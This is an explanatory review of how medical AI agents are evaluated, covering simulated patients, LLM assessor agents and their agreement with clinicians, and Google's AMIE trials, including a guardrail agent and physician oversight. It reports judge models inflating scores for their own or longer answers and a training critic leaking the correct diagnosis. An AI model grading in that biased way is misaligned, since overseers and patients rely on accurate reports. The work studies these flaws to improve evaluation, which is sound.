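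Information was lost at two points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations with users, compared with 91% to 99% when they received the whole scenario. In the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 opening messages left out important information, which users supplied later in only seven cases. Users then often left the correct suggestion out of their answers. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions, only about a third of them correct, and users had no good way to choose among them.

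The models made some of the errors themselves. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard. The second problem is more serious, because a consistent overestimate would be easy to correct. Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating the simulated scores to the human ones. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between two scenarios in the simulation matched a 10-point difference among people. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.20 to 0.33, depending on the model. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, which indicates no relationship. The margins of error are wide because there were only ten scenarios per model.

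The simulated users also agreed with one another much more than real people given the same scenario did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did.

The study ran from August to October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions or give clearer advice. The simulated users had no personality or forgetfulness and all ran on one model, so a more elaborate agent might predict people's behavior better. The participants were reading about symptoms rather than having them, and someone with a terrible headache may describe it differently. But many simulators use patient agents as simple as these, and there is the same reason to doubt their scores until someone compares them with real people.

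### When consistent facts are enough

Patient agents can be used at scale, give every candidate identical cases and pose no risk to patients, but how realistic they need to be depends on what they are used for.

Some uses of patient agents need little more than consistent facts. A developer may want to know whether a new version of a doctor agent still asks about allergies before it prescribes, and a student may want to practise asking about family history. In both cases, the patient agent has to answer relevant questions correctly every time. SDBench's gatekeeper is good enough for this kind of test. Extra personality could even be a nuisance, because it adds random variation to the scores.

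Other uses depend on realistic behaviour, such as estimating how accurate a doctor agent will be in a clinic, finding out whether patients will understand and follow its advice, and teaching a student to talk to a frightened teenager. A patient agent that understands every explanation can't show that the explanations are too complicated. For these uses, developers need evidence that the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes as the people it replaces, in similar proportions.

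Patient agents are probably more useful for comparing doctor agents than for predicting their scores with real patients. If one doctor agent finds twice as many key facts as another when questioning the same patient agents, it is probably better at asking for facts. But an agent that finds 80% of the key facts in these tests may not find 80% with real patients, and even the ranking could change if one agent copes better with vague or rambling answers.

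### Practice for medical students

Teaching tests this distinction well, because students need both facts to discover and people to talk to. *Artificial intelligence–powered virtual standardized patients in teaching history-taking skills to medical students* (Dang, Luong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI patients with human standardised patients at a university in Vietnam. The 67 third-year students had no formal training in history-taking. One group practised with AI patients on laptops and the other with trained people.

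In the OSCE at the end of the course, the AI group averaged 6.5 out of 10 and the other group 6.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The examiners didn't know how each student had practised. On a written test scored out of 10, the AI group improved by 5.15 points and the other group by 4.73. Student satisfaction was also similar.

In their planned analysis, Dang and colleagues found no advantage for AI patients. An analysis they added afterwards suggests that the two groups' OSCE results were within one point of each other. But they randomised four whole classes rather than individual students, so one unusually good class could have affected the result. The trial also had no group that went without practice, so it can't show how much either kind of patient contributed to the OSCE scores.

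He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Large Language Model–Powered Virtual Standardized Patients on History-Taking*, studied AI patients as extra practice. Their system has a patient agent, an assessor agent that scores the interview and a third agent that writes feedback. Students at a Chinese medical school could practise on 11 cases in their own time, alongside the usual teaching with human standardised patients and at the bedside.

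The final examination used human standardised patients and cases that weren't in the practice set. Forty students who had used the system averaged 87.7 out of 100, compared with 83.7 for 40 similar students who had not used it, a gap of about four points with a margin of error from 0.6 to 7.4. This is encouraging because the students' skills had to carry over from an AI patient to a person.

However, the students chose whether to use the system, and keener students may have been more likely to sign up. Matching on sex, degree course and earlier scores can't fully remove that difference. The users also had more practice overall, so the study doesn't show whether an AI patient is better than an extra hour with a classmate playing the part.

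Students who began with high scores appeared to gain about six points, and the rest about three. These subgroups are small, so the difference is uncertain. He and colleagues suggest that students need a certain level of knowledge before they can benefit from practising alone, in which case weaker students may need a teacher to go through the feedback with them.

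## Assessor agents compared with clinicians

Language models graded many of the consultations described so far because doctors cannot read thousands of transcripts. On several kinds of judgement, these assessor agents agree with clinicians about as often as clinicians agree with one another. However, they tend to favour longer answers and answers from their own model, and they can follow a marking scheme correctly but still miss a dangerous mistake.

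### What assessor agents grade

An assessor agent may grade the doctor agent's final diagnosis, its questions, the safety of its advice, or its manner. The diagnosis is usually the easiest to grade because the case record contains the right answer, but the record has no right answer for whether the doctor agent explained a heart attack kindly.

| Method | What the assessor does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
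| Reference answer | Compares the diagnosis with the one in the record | Needs a known answer |
| Rubric | Checks the consultation against written criteria, such as "asks whether the pain spreads" | Ignores whatever the criteria leave out |
| Pairwise choice | Reads two consultations and picks the better one | Needs many comparisons (190 pairs for 20 doctor agents) |
| Panel | Several models grade, and a program takes the majority or average, as in SycoEval-EM | Models can share the same mistake |

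Grading by language models has spread quickly in healthcare research. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found seven studies that used it in 2024 and 81 in 2025. OpenAI's models did the grading in two-thirds of the 134 studies reviewed, and only 18 combined several judgements.

Checks on language model graders have lagged behind their use. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the rest involved a median of three. Thirty-six of the 49 did not test the grader for bias.

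### Agreement corrected for chance

Suppose that a doctor and an assessor agent each mark 80 of 100 diagnoses as correct. They both accept 74 and both reject 14, so they agree on 88. That sounds impressive, but two graders who each accepted 80 diagnoses at random would also agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, pₒ is 0.88. By chance, both graders would accept in 0.8 × 0.8 of cases and both would reject in 0.2 × 0.2, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. An assessor that accepted everything would agree with the doctor on 80 diagnoses, but its kappa would be zero.

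Some studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can handle more than two raters. Others use macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "criterion met" and "criterion not met". Macro F1 scores look higher than kappa. The assessor in the example has a macro F1 of 0.81, and one that guessed at random but accepted the right number of diagnoses would score about 0.5. A macro F1 of 0.7 therefore indicates much weaker agreement than a kappa of 0.7.

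### The judge in SDBench

SDBench's judge runs on OpenAI's o3. It has the whole case file and a physician-written rubric that covers the disease, its cause, its location in the body, and how specific and complete the diagnosis is. The rubric allows for different wording. For example, "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*" can both pass because doctors may treat them identically.

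To check the judge, Nori and colleagues had in-house physicians grade 56 diagnoses from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and 56 from human doctors. Agreement (kappa) between the physicians and the judge was 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. The physicians and the judge disagreed on only five diagnoses, and in four of these the physicians thought the judge had been too strict. The check therefore gives no sign that the judge inflated MAI-DxO's accuracy.

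The gap between the two kappas is not very meaningful, because two or three verdicts could account for all of it. If about 85% of the AI's diagnoses were right, chance agreement would be about 0.75, and one extra disagreement would lower kappa by 0.07.

A more serious limitation is that the judge was tested on few AI errors. At 85% accuracy, only about eight of the AI's 56 diagnoses were wrong. With so small a sample, even a judge that rejected all eight might wrongly accept up to 30% of the AI's errors in the long run. The doctors' set contained far more wrong diagnoses, but these may be easier to reject than the AI's errors, which may be plausible and close to the correct diagnosis.

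### Grading the questions in MedKGEval

A doctor agent can reach the right diagnosis by luck or miss it despite excellent questioning, so some assessors also grade how it gathered information. *MedKGEval* (Yu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) simulates consultations using a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links diseases, symptoms and medicines. Its judge receives the relevant facts and grades each of the doctor agent's turns as the conversation proceeds. It scores history-taking 0 if the information collected could not support any diagnosis, 1 if the agent missed features that would distinguish one disease from another, and 2 if the questioning was orderly and covered the key features.

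Yu and colleagues chose the judge by comparing three models with human raters. The table gives each model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its score and the human score, so lower is better.

| Judge model | Medication advice: correctness | Medication advice: completeness | Diagnosis: correctness | Diagnosis: history-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
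| Qwen3-32B | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

QwQ-32B was clearly the best of the three, but these figures do not show that it was good enough. Mean absolute error does not correct for chance. If human raters gave a history-taking score of 1 in 80% of cases and 0 or 2 in the rest, a judge that always answered 1 would have an error of only 0.20. Yu and colleagues also give no figure for agreement among the human raters.

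The history-taking scores still showed a difference between models that the diagnostic scores did not. In English, DeepSeek-R1-671B and Llama 3.1 70B scored about equally on diagnosis (0.45 and 0.48 out of 1), but they scored 0.28 and 0.70 on history-taking. DeepSeek-R1 committed to a diagnosis after an average of 1.11 turns, so it hardly questioned the patient. By contrast, 3MDBench's assessor gave an agent nearly full marks for asking about symptoms even though the agent had missed many of them. A history-taking grade is probably more informative when the judge has a list of the relevant facts.

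### HealthBench's grader and doctors who disagree

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests replies to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 decides whether each reply meets each criterion. Physicians also made 60,896 of these decisions, on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for the grader against the physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) obtained 0.707 in a separate check on 3,000 of the graded replies, so the result is reproducible.

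The grader's macro F1 of 0.71, where guessing would score about 0.5, is within the range physicians achieved against one another. According to the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, that range was 0.569 to 0.730, compared with 0.572 to 0.706 between models and physicians. The grader is therefore roughly as good as another physician at a task on which physicians often disagree.

Borgohain and Mariathas investigated the disagreements between physicians, which occurred in 22.5% of cases. Most of the variation in verdicts (81.8%) was specific to the case, and 15.8% came from the choice of criterion. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4%, so a few unusually strict or lenient doctors were not the cause. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad replies and split on borderline ones.

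The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when context was missing or the question was ambiguous as in cases with no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test designers could therefore prevent some disagreements by supplying the missing facts, although missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

Agreement also depends on which model's answers the physicians are grading. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared a group of 90 physicians with a group of 45, who applied the same criteria to answers from 23 model runs. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, was below 0.6 in only 5% to 7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in about 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. So a grader that matches physicians on one model's answers may have a harder task with another's.

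### Mistakes that the rubric does not mention

An assessor can apply every criterion correctly and still give full marks to a dangerous answer. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a hundredfold dosing error left the score practically unchanged.

One error was planted in each of a set of answers written by o3, chosen from 13 types such as a wrong diagnosis, a missed drug interaction or a wrong dose. The assessor then graded the original and altered versions with the same rubric. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, checked a sample of the planted errors. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

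The original and altered versions most often tied on HealthBench and two similar tests. Farrow and colleagues counted a pair as 1 if the original scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the altered version scored higher. HealthBench averaged 0.599, the highest of the three but only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. Its rubrics favoured the original in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least often, even though the reviewers strongly agreed that these could affect care.

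Ties remained the most common result with two other grading models, so a better grader would probably not solve the problem. A rubric writer cannot predict every wrong number a model might produce, and a physician applying the same criteria would presumably have missed many of the same errors. Grading can therefore agree closely with physicians and still overlook something important, which would make it reliable but not valid in the terms used earlier.

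One alternative is to have a program look up each claim. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. The program flagged the planted error in about 78% of them, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of those claims may have been real mistakes by o3, and a doctor would still have to check what the program flagged.

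### Suicide-risk conversations in VERA-MH

VERA-MH, developed by the mental health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. One agent plays a user with a set level of risk, and an assessor agent grades the conversation on whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do.

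The first version of the judge was too lenient. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, compared it with 15 clinicians and found it matched their ratings 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the criterion. The judge and a clinician both chose "best practice" 162 times, but in another 143 ratings the judge chose it when the clinician rated the response as neutral or a missed opportunity. The clinicians also disagreed with one another.

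The developers revised the rubric and the judge and trained the clinicians to use the new rubric. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) then tested the revised rubric and judge on 90 simulated conversations, each rated by three of six clinicians. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between their majority rating and the judge, which ran on GPT-4o.

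When the judge was treated as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76, practically the same as without it. This is a fairer test than comparing the two earlier figures, which do not mean that the judge was more reliable than a clinician, since a majority rating removes some of the quirks of individual raters.

The judge was less dependable on the most serious ratings. Bentley and colleagues tried four models as the judge. When most clinicians saw a high potential for harm, the models agreed in 77.4% to 84.9% of cases and missed the rest. Overall, GPT-4o underestimated the danger about as often as it overestimated it (4.5% and 3.9% of its comparisons with individual clinicians). But a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm if a developer uses the result to decide whether to release a chatbot.

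Clinicians also sometimes disagreed starkly. In 27.5% of these disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and received feedback during the study, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

### How grading errors distort a score

A judge's **sensitivity** is the share of right answers that it marks as right, and its **specificity** is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong. The score it reports for a doctor agent is

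observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose that system A is right 70% of the time, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. It accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so the system scores

0.95 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.725, or 72.5%.

System B is right only 68% of the time. If the judge graded it in the same way, it would score 71.0% and still come second. But suppose that B's wrong answers are more persuasive, and the judge's specificity for them is only 0.60. B then scores

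0.95 × 0.68 + 0.40 × 0.32 = 0.774, or 77.4%.

The worse system now leads by almost five points. A judge can reverse the ranking like this when its errors depend on the system, and grading more cases will not correct this. If the judge makes the same errors with every system and is better than chance, its errors distort the scores but don't change the ranking.

If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity for each system, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

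true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For system A, this gives (0.725 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 70%. The correction is only as accurate as the two estimates it uses. An estimated specificity of 0.80 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points when it is based on 100 wrong answers. A system that is right 70% of the time has to produce more than 300 answers to yield 100 wrong ones.

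### When a model grades its own answers

A judge's specificity is likely to differ between systems if one of them runs on the same model as the judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with tasks that a program could check. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. The error rates were small, because GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, but it still treated wrong answers very differently depending on which model wrote them.

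The same study covered HealthBench, using the majority verdict of five models as the reference because no program could check the answers. GPT-5 inflated its own scores by more than four points out of 100 relative to how it scored other models, and the small Gemma 3 4B inflated its own by almost 11. The Llama judges showed no such preference, so a model's family is a reason to check for bias but doesn't prove it. Judges were more likely to favour themselves on criteria about communication or emergency referrals than on those about accuracy.

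Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) studied newer models in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight favoured their own answers, by margins from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

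Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear which rankings were most accurate. But the judges cannot all have ranked their own answers correctly, because the true positions of eight answers must average 4.5, and a bias of 1.22 means the judges placed their own at about 3.4 on average.

In 200 simulated consultations, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. For the written questions, neither removing the rubric nor revealing which model had written each answer changed the result much. The judges therefore seem to respond to something in the writing, such as its style or structure, that remains when the names are hidden.

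An answer twice as long also ranked 1.31 places higher, and a full consultation with twice as much text from the doctor agent ranked 2.7 places higher. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage because they can cover more. However, Ansari and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which long answers scored well even when researchers attached them to unrelated questions.

The risk is greatest when one model plays the doctor, the patient and the assessor, because all three share its errors. In the chest-pain consultation, if the doctor agent wrongly took a single normal troponin result to rule out a heart attack, the assessor agent would miss the error. A reference diagnosis of NSTEMI would expose it, so sharing a model is less risky when the assessor has the correct answer.

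Such overlaps are common. An early VERA-MH test used Claude Opus as user, chatbot and judge, and Bentley and colleagues now advise against letting a model grade itself. In their later study, GPT-4o agreed best with clinicians on conversations in which it was also the chatbot, but clinicians also agreed best with one another on those conversations, which may have been easier to grade. In MedKGEval, QwQ-32B is both patient and judge, and one of the doctor agents is Qwen3, from the same developer. Qwen3 did not come first on any measure, so any favouritism towards it did not determine which agent ranked first.

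### Checks that make an assessor usable

The basic check is to have several clinicians grade a sample using the same instructions as the assessor, then compare its agreement with the clinicians to their agreement with each other. It is best to decide in advance what level of agreement is good enough. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) did this with 159 answers and three senior physicians. It tested each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician to settle disagreements. The assessor passed if its macro F1 was at least as high as the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average.

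The second condition is flawed because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes the condition easier to meet. Requiring the whole interval to lie above a fixed minimum would avoid this.

The sample should include answers from every system in the comparison, with enough wrong ones to estimate specificity for each. Researchers should also plant some errors that the rubric doesn't mention. Using judges from several model families reduces self-preference, though Pombal and colleagues found that a mixed panel did not remove it. They also found that criteria the judges disagree on are more prone to the bias, so these are good ones for a doctor to review.

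After such checks, the evidence supports using assessor agents for some judgements much more than for others:

| Judgement | Reasonable use of an assessor agent |
|---|---|
| Final diagnosis, with a known answer | Grade all cases, with doctors checking a sample from each system |
| Whether the doctor agent obtained listed facts | Grade all cases, if the list is specific |
| Safety of a conversation | Find likely problems, with clinicians also reading some of the conversations it passed |
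| Doses and numerical thresholds | Flag claims for a drug database or pharmacist to check |
| Quality of reasoning | Compare versions of one system, with similar lengths and an unrelated judge |
| Empathy and clarity | Give developers rough feedback before people judge the conversation |

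## Trials with human actors as patients

When a trained actor replaces the patient agent, the doctor agent talks to a human instead of another language model. An actor playing the man with chest pain may misread a long question, answer only half of it or lose patience. He can also say afterwards whether the doctor agent listened and explained things clearly, which a patient agent can only imitate. Saggar and colleagues suspect that two language models reinforce each other's habits, but an actor and a doctor agent cannot do this because they share no training.

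Actors are still easier patients than real ones. They have been told which symptoms matter, they are not in pain, and bad advice does not harm them. Each scenario has an agreed answer, so a trial measures how well the doctor matches that answer, not whether the patient would have recovered. In the first trial below, the actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, who probably describe symptoms more clearly than most real patients do.

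Google has run several trials of AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) with human actors as patients. The trials adapt the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) to text chat. Later versions of AMIE divide the consultation among more agents than the first did.

### AMIE's training by self-play

The original AMIE used several agents in training but only one in the consultation. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, built it on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. They had 98,919 transcripts of real American consultations, but these did not cover many diseases and were full of interruptions, slang and ambiguous remarks, so they also used AMIE to generate consultations in which it played every role.

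AMIE first writes a case using passages that a program finds on the web about who gets a disease, its symptoms and its treatment. The case gives the patient a history and some questions for the doctor. AMIE then plays the patient, the doctor and a moderator that decides when the conversation is over.

Next, a critic agent with access to the diagnosis reads the dialogue and gives the doctor agent feedback on how to improve. In the chest-pain case, the feedback might be that the doctor agent never asked whether the pain spreads. The doctor agent then starts again with the same patient, and the cycle of feedback and retry runs twice. The program discards dialogues in which the doctor agent missed the diagnosis and uses the rest to train the next version of AMIE, which goes through the same process. Each round produced 11,686 dialogues about 5,230 conditions. This training changes the model itself,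 unlike the method in Agent Hospital, where doctor agents improve by looking up past cases.

A critic that is given the correct diagnosis can also leak it to the doctor agent. If the critic tells the doctor agent to ask about the left arm, the agent may do so in the next dialogue even though the patient has said nothing to prompt it. The filter would not catch this, because such dialogues end in the correct diagnosis.

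In a consultation, AMIE works alone but takes three steps before each reply. It summarises the case so far, including the most likely diagnoses and any missing information, drafts a reply, and then revises the draft for accuracy, empathy and format.

### The first trial against doctors

Twenty actors and 20 primary care doctors, half of them in Canada and half in India, took part in the first trial. An actor performed each of 159 scenarios twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order. Nobody told the actors whether they were talking to AMIE or a doctor. Each conversation lasted up to 20 minutes. AMIE and the doctor then each listed between three and ten possible diagnoses and recommended tests and treatment. Three specialists in the relevant field rated both sets of answers and both transcripts without knowing which came from AMIE.

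AMIE's list was more likely than the doctors' to contain the correct diagnosis, whether the specialists counted only the first entry or all ten. The doctors named only 5.4 diagnoses on average, which makes the comparison of long lists unfair to them but doesn't affect the comparison of first choices. An automated grader found a similar trend, though AMIE's lead was statistically significant only for lists of four or more diagnoses.

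The specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. These ratings are not independent, because a rater who likes a consultation will tend to score it higher on everything from politeness to the treatment plan. The specialists found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in whether the patient needed escalation to an in-person or video consultation, or in how often each stated things that were false or that the patient had never said.

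*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), the preprint of this study, used 149 scenarios. The journal version uses 159, ten of which describe patients with no new disease of concern. AMIE seemed to do better on those too, but ten cases are too few to show whether it raises false alarms. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that most of primary care consists of ruling out disease.

To find out why AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the doctors, the researchers also gave it the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and asked for a diagnosis. AMIE did about as well as it had with its own transcripts, and clearly better than the doctors themselves. It was therefore about as good as the doctors at questioning the patient and better at interpreting the answers. If that holds in practice, a doctor could interview the patient, give AMIE the transcript and keep most of the gain in diagnostic accuracy.

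The finding is surprising given the simulator results, in which doctor agents often failed because they had not asked for something they needed. Taking a history may have been fairly easy in these scenarios, since both AMIE and the doctors had usually learned enough within the first ten turns. Patients who volunteer less might reveal a difference between AMIE and the doctors.

### A second agent for the treatment plan

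After a diagnosis, a clinician must still decide which drug to prescribe, at what dose, and what to do if it fails. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) therefore split AMIE into two agents in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*. The dialogue agent talks to the patient and replies within a few seconds, while the management agent takes up to a minute to prepare a plan from clinical guidelines.

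The management agent searches 627 guideline documents and reads about six of them in full. It drafts four plans, merges them into one, and cites a guideline for individual recommendations. The dialogue agent receives an updated plan every few turns, so the plan can lag slightly behind the conversation. Both agents run on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Palepu and colleagues trained further for the dialogue role.

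In the trial, actors performed each of 100 three-visit scenarios twice, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care doctors. New symptoms, test results and reactions to treatment emerged between visits. In many scenarios the patient had several illnesses or was not fully truthful. The doctors could search the same guidelines as AMIE.

*Nature* published the study in June 2026 alongside the MIRA paper, and Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* covers both. The preprint used one specialist's rating per case, while the final version uses the median of three. The table shows the percentage of favourable ratings at the first, second and third visits, as reported in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026).

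| Specialists' judgement | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95, 96, 98 | 72, 80, 81 |
| Recommended appropriate treatments | 87, 90, 94 | 66, 62, 71 |
| Treatments precise enough | 96, 95, 95 | 62, 65, 67 |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 91, 93, 97 | 78, 75, 79 |
| Chose applicable guidelines | 91, 92, 91 | 87, 94, 92 |
| No significant error | 96, 96, 98 | 90, 91, 89 |
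| Avoided inappropriate tests | 91, 91, 88 | 82, 86, 90 |

AMIE and a doctor saw the same patient, so the cases useful for comparing them are those where only one did well. At the first visit, the specialists approved both plans in 70 scenarios, neither in three, only AMIE's in 25 and only the doctor's in two. If AMIE and the doctors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about six times in a million.

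The gap was widest for precision. A precise plan specifies the antibiotic, the dose and the length of the course, rather than just "prescribe an antibiotic". Some of that gap would probably close in a real clinic, where ordering software fills in standard doses. AMIE's lead in avoiding significant errors was six points at the first visit, which could be due to chance, and was statistically significant only at the third.

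A referee asked whether the comparison was fair, since the guidelines came from the United Kingdom and the doctors from Canada and India. The doctors chose applicable guidelines about as often as AMIE did, so they could apparently find the right document. But their treatments followed the guidelines less often than AMIE's did, perhaps because doctors are unlikely to read 40 pages while a patient waits.

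*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) adds images to the trials. The actors could upload skin photographs, laboratory results and ECG tracings during the chat, and the researchers used a smartphone to photograph some images on a screen, imitating what patients send. The man with chest pain could then show the doctor his ECG, which makes the test more realistic, although an actor still plays him.

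### Guardrailed AMIE

In most health systems, only a licensed professional may take responsibility for a patient's diagnosis or treatment. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) introduces guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of AMIE that interviews the patient and leaves the decision to a doctor, who can review the case later. g-AMIE runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash and has three agents.

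The dialogue agent takes a general history, asks further questions to distinguish between the most likely diagnoses, and then gives the patient a summary to correct. The guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If a reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, the agent rewrites it, up to three times. After the interview, a note-writing agent sets out what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The supervising doctor reads the note and draft message alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

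In the chest-pain case, the rule seems to forbid telling the man to call an ambulance, because that is a recommendation tailored to him, yet he cannot wait for a doctor to open his file. In interviews after the trial, supervising doctors asked for more options, including calling the patient back and sending an ambulance.

Actors performed each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kinds of notes. Twenty doctors with more experience supervised without knowing who had done the interview, and 19 others rated the results.

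| Outcome (% of scenarios) | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individual advice during the interview | 90.0 | 71.7 | 91.7 |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
| Supervisor approved the message, edited or not | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Good overall quality after supervision | 68.3 | 35.0 | 43.3 |

g-AMIE also covered 64.2% of the warning signs listed for each scenario, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. An automated grader running on g-AMIE's own model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the diagnoses against the correct answers.

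The doctors had the most trouble withholding advice, which they normally give as part of their job. Before the supervisor had agreed, one told a pregnant patient taking epilepsy medicine that blood tests were on order. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating such results as a measure of how clinicians perform at work, because the doctors had no training in this procedure and the researchers had designed it around an AI system.

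The raters found no scenario in which g-AMIE definitely gave individual advice, though they had doubts about some. With 60 scenarios, the true rate could still be up to about 5%. In a separate test on 100 older AMIE dialogues, the guardrail model classified 96% of the turns correctly. That figure probably overstates its accuracy, because the researchers had tuned its instructions on dialogues from the same collection and took the correct labels from the two of three medical students who agreed most with each other. If few turns contained advice, a guardrail that flagged no turns would also have scored well.

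Supervision is the main safeguard in this design, but it did not reliably improve the results. The supervisors' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses better in four of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. Their edits improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 scenarios. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean partly explains this, since a good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse. Even so, independent raters judged that the supervisor had edited the patient message inappropriately in 43.3% of cases.

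The supervisors caught some serious problems, often adding missing tests or more urgent care, and they could generally correct facts that g-AMIE had got wrong. In one note, g-AMIE left out pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A supervisor can find such a mistake only by reading the transcript as well as the note, and g-AMIE's notes were already much longer than the clinicians'.

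Reviewing a g-AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation did in the first AMIE trial. For a 20-minute consultation, that would mean about 12 minutes of reading and editing. Several supervisors found this work mentally demanding. The 40% figure comes from comparing two studies with different doctors and scenarios.

### What the extra roles contributed

These results don't show how much AMIE's performance depends on its division into roles, because the trials compared it only with people. The first trial didn't test AMIE without self-play, and the g-AMIE trial didn't test the system without its guardrail agent. A trial could isolate the effect by having the actors also consult the plain base model, given one good set of instructions and the same guidelines. This would be practical, since the actors in the g-AMIE trial already performed every scenario three times.

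Palepu and colleagues made this kind of comparison after a referee asked for one, but they used AI patients and an AI grader instead of actors and specialists. They tested plain Gemini 1.5 Flash, the version of it specially trained for AMIE, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model ran with and without the management agent, and with and without the dialogue agent's extra reasoning steps, making 12 combinations. They report that the management agent and the extra steps together raised scores on most criteria. The special training improved history-taking and diagnosis but lowered some other scores.

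The choice of base model seems to have mattered more. One referee pointed out in the *Peer Review File* that plain Gemini 2.5 Flash substantially outscored AMIE's version of 1.5 Flash, and that the management agent and extra steps added very little on many criteria. The referee asked whether newer base models had already overtaken AMIE. Another referee, Cheng-Kuang Wu, concluded that the gains came mainly from progress in the base models, though he thought this was a useful finding.

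A written test of medication knowledge gave similar results. Palepu and colleagues rebuilt AMIE on Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared it with other models on questions drawn from American drug labels. With access to the labels, AMIE and GPT-5 both scored 76.3%. AMIE's task was harder because it had to find the right label, which GPT-5 was given. But plain Gemini 2.5 Pro also roughly matched AMIE. MAI-DxO's panel likewise added little accuracy to the strongest models.

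The guardrail agent has to be justified differently because it is meant to stop certain replies, not to improve the diagnosis. A separate checker is useful if it blocks advice that the dialogue agent would otherwise give, and developers can test it without running a whole consultation. Judging its usefulness in the trial would require a count of the replies it blocked, including harmless ones, and that count is missing.

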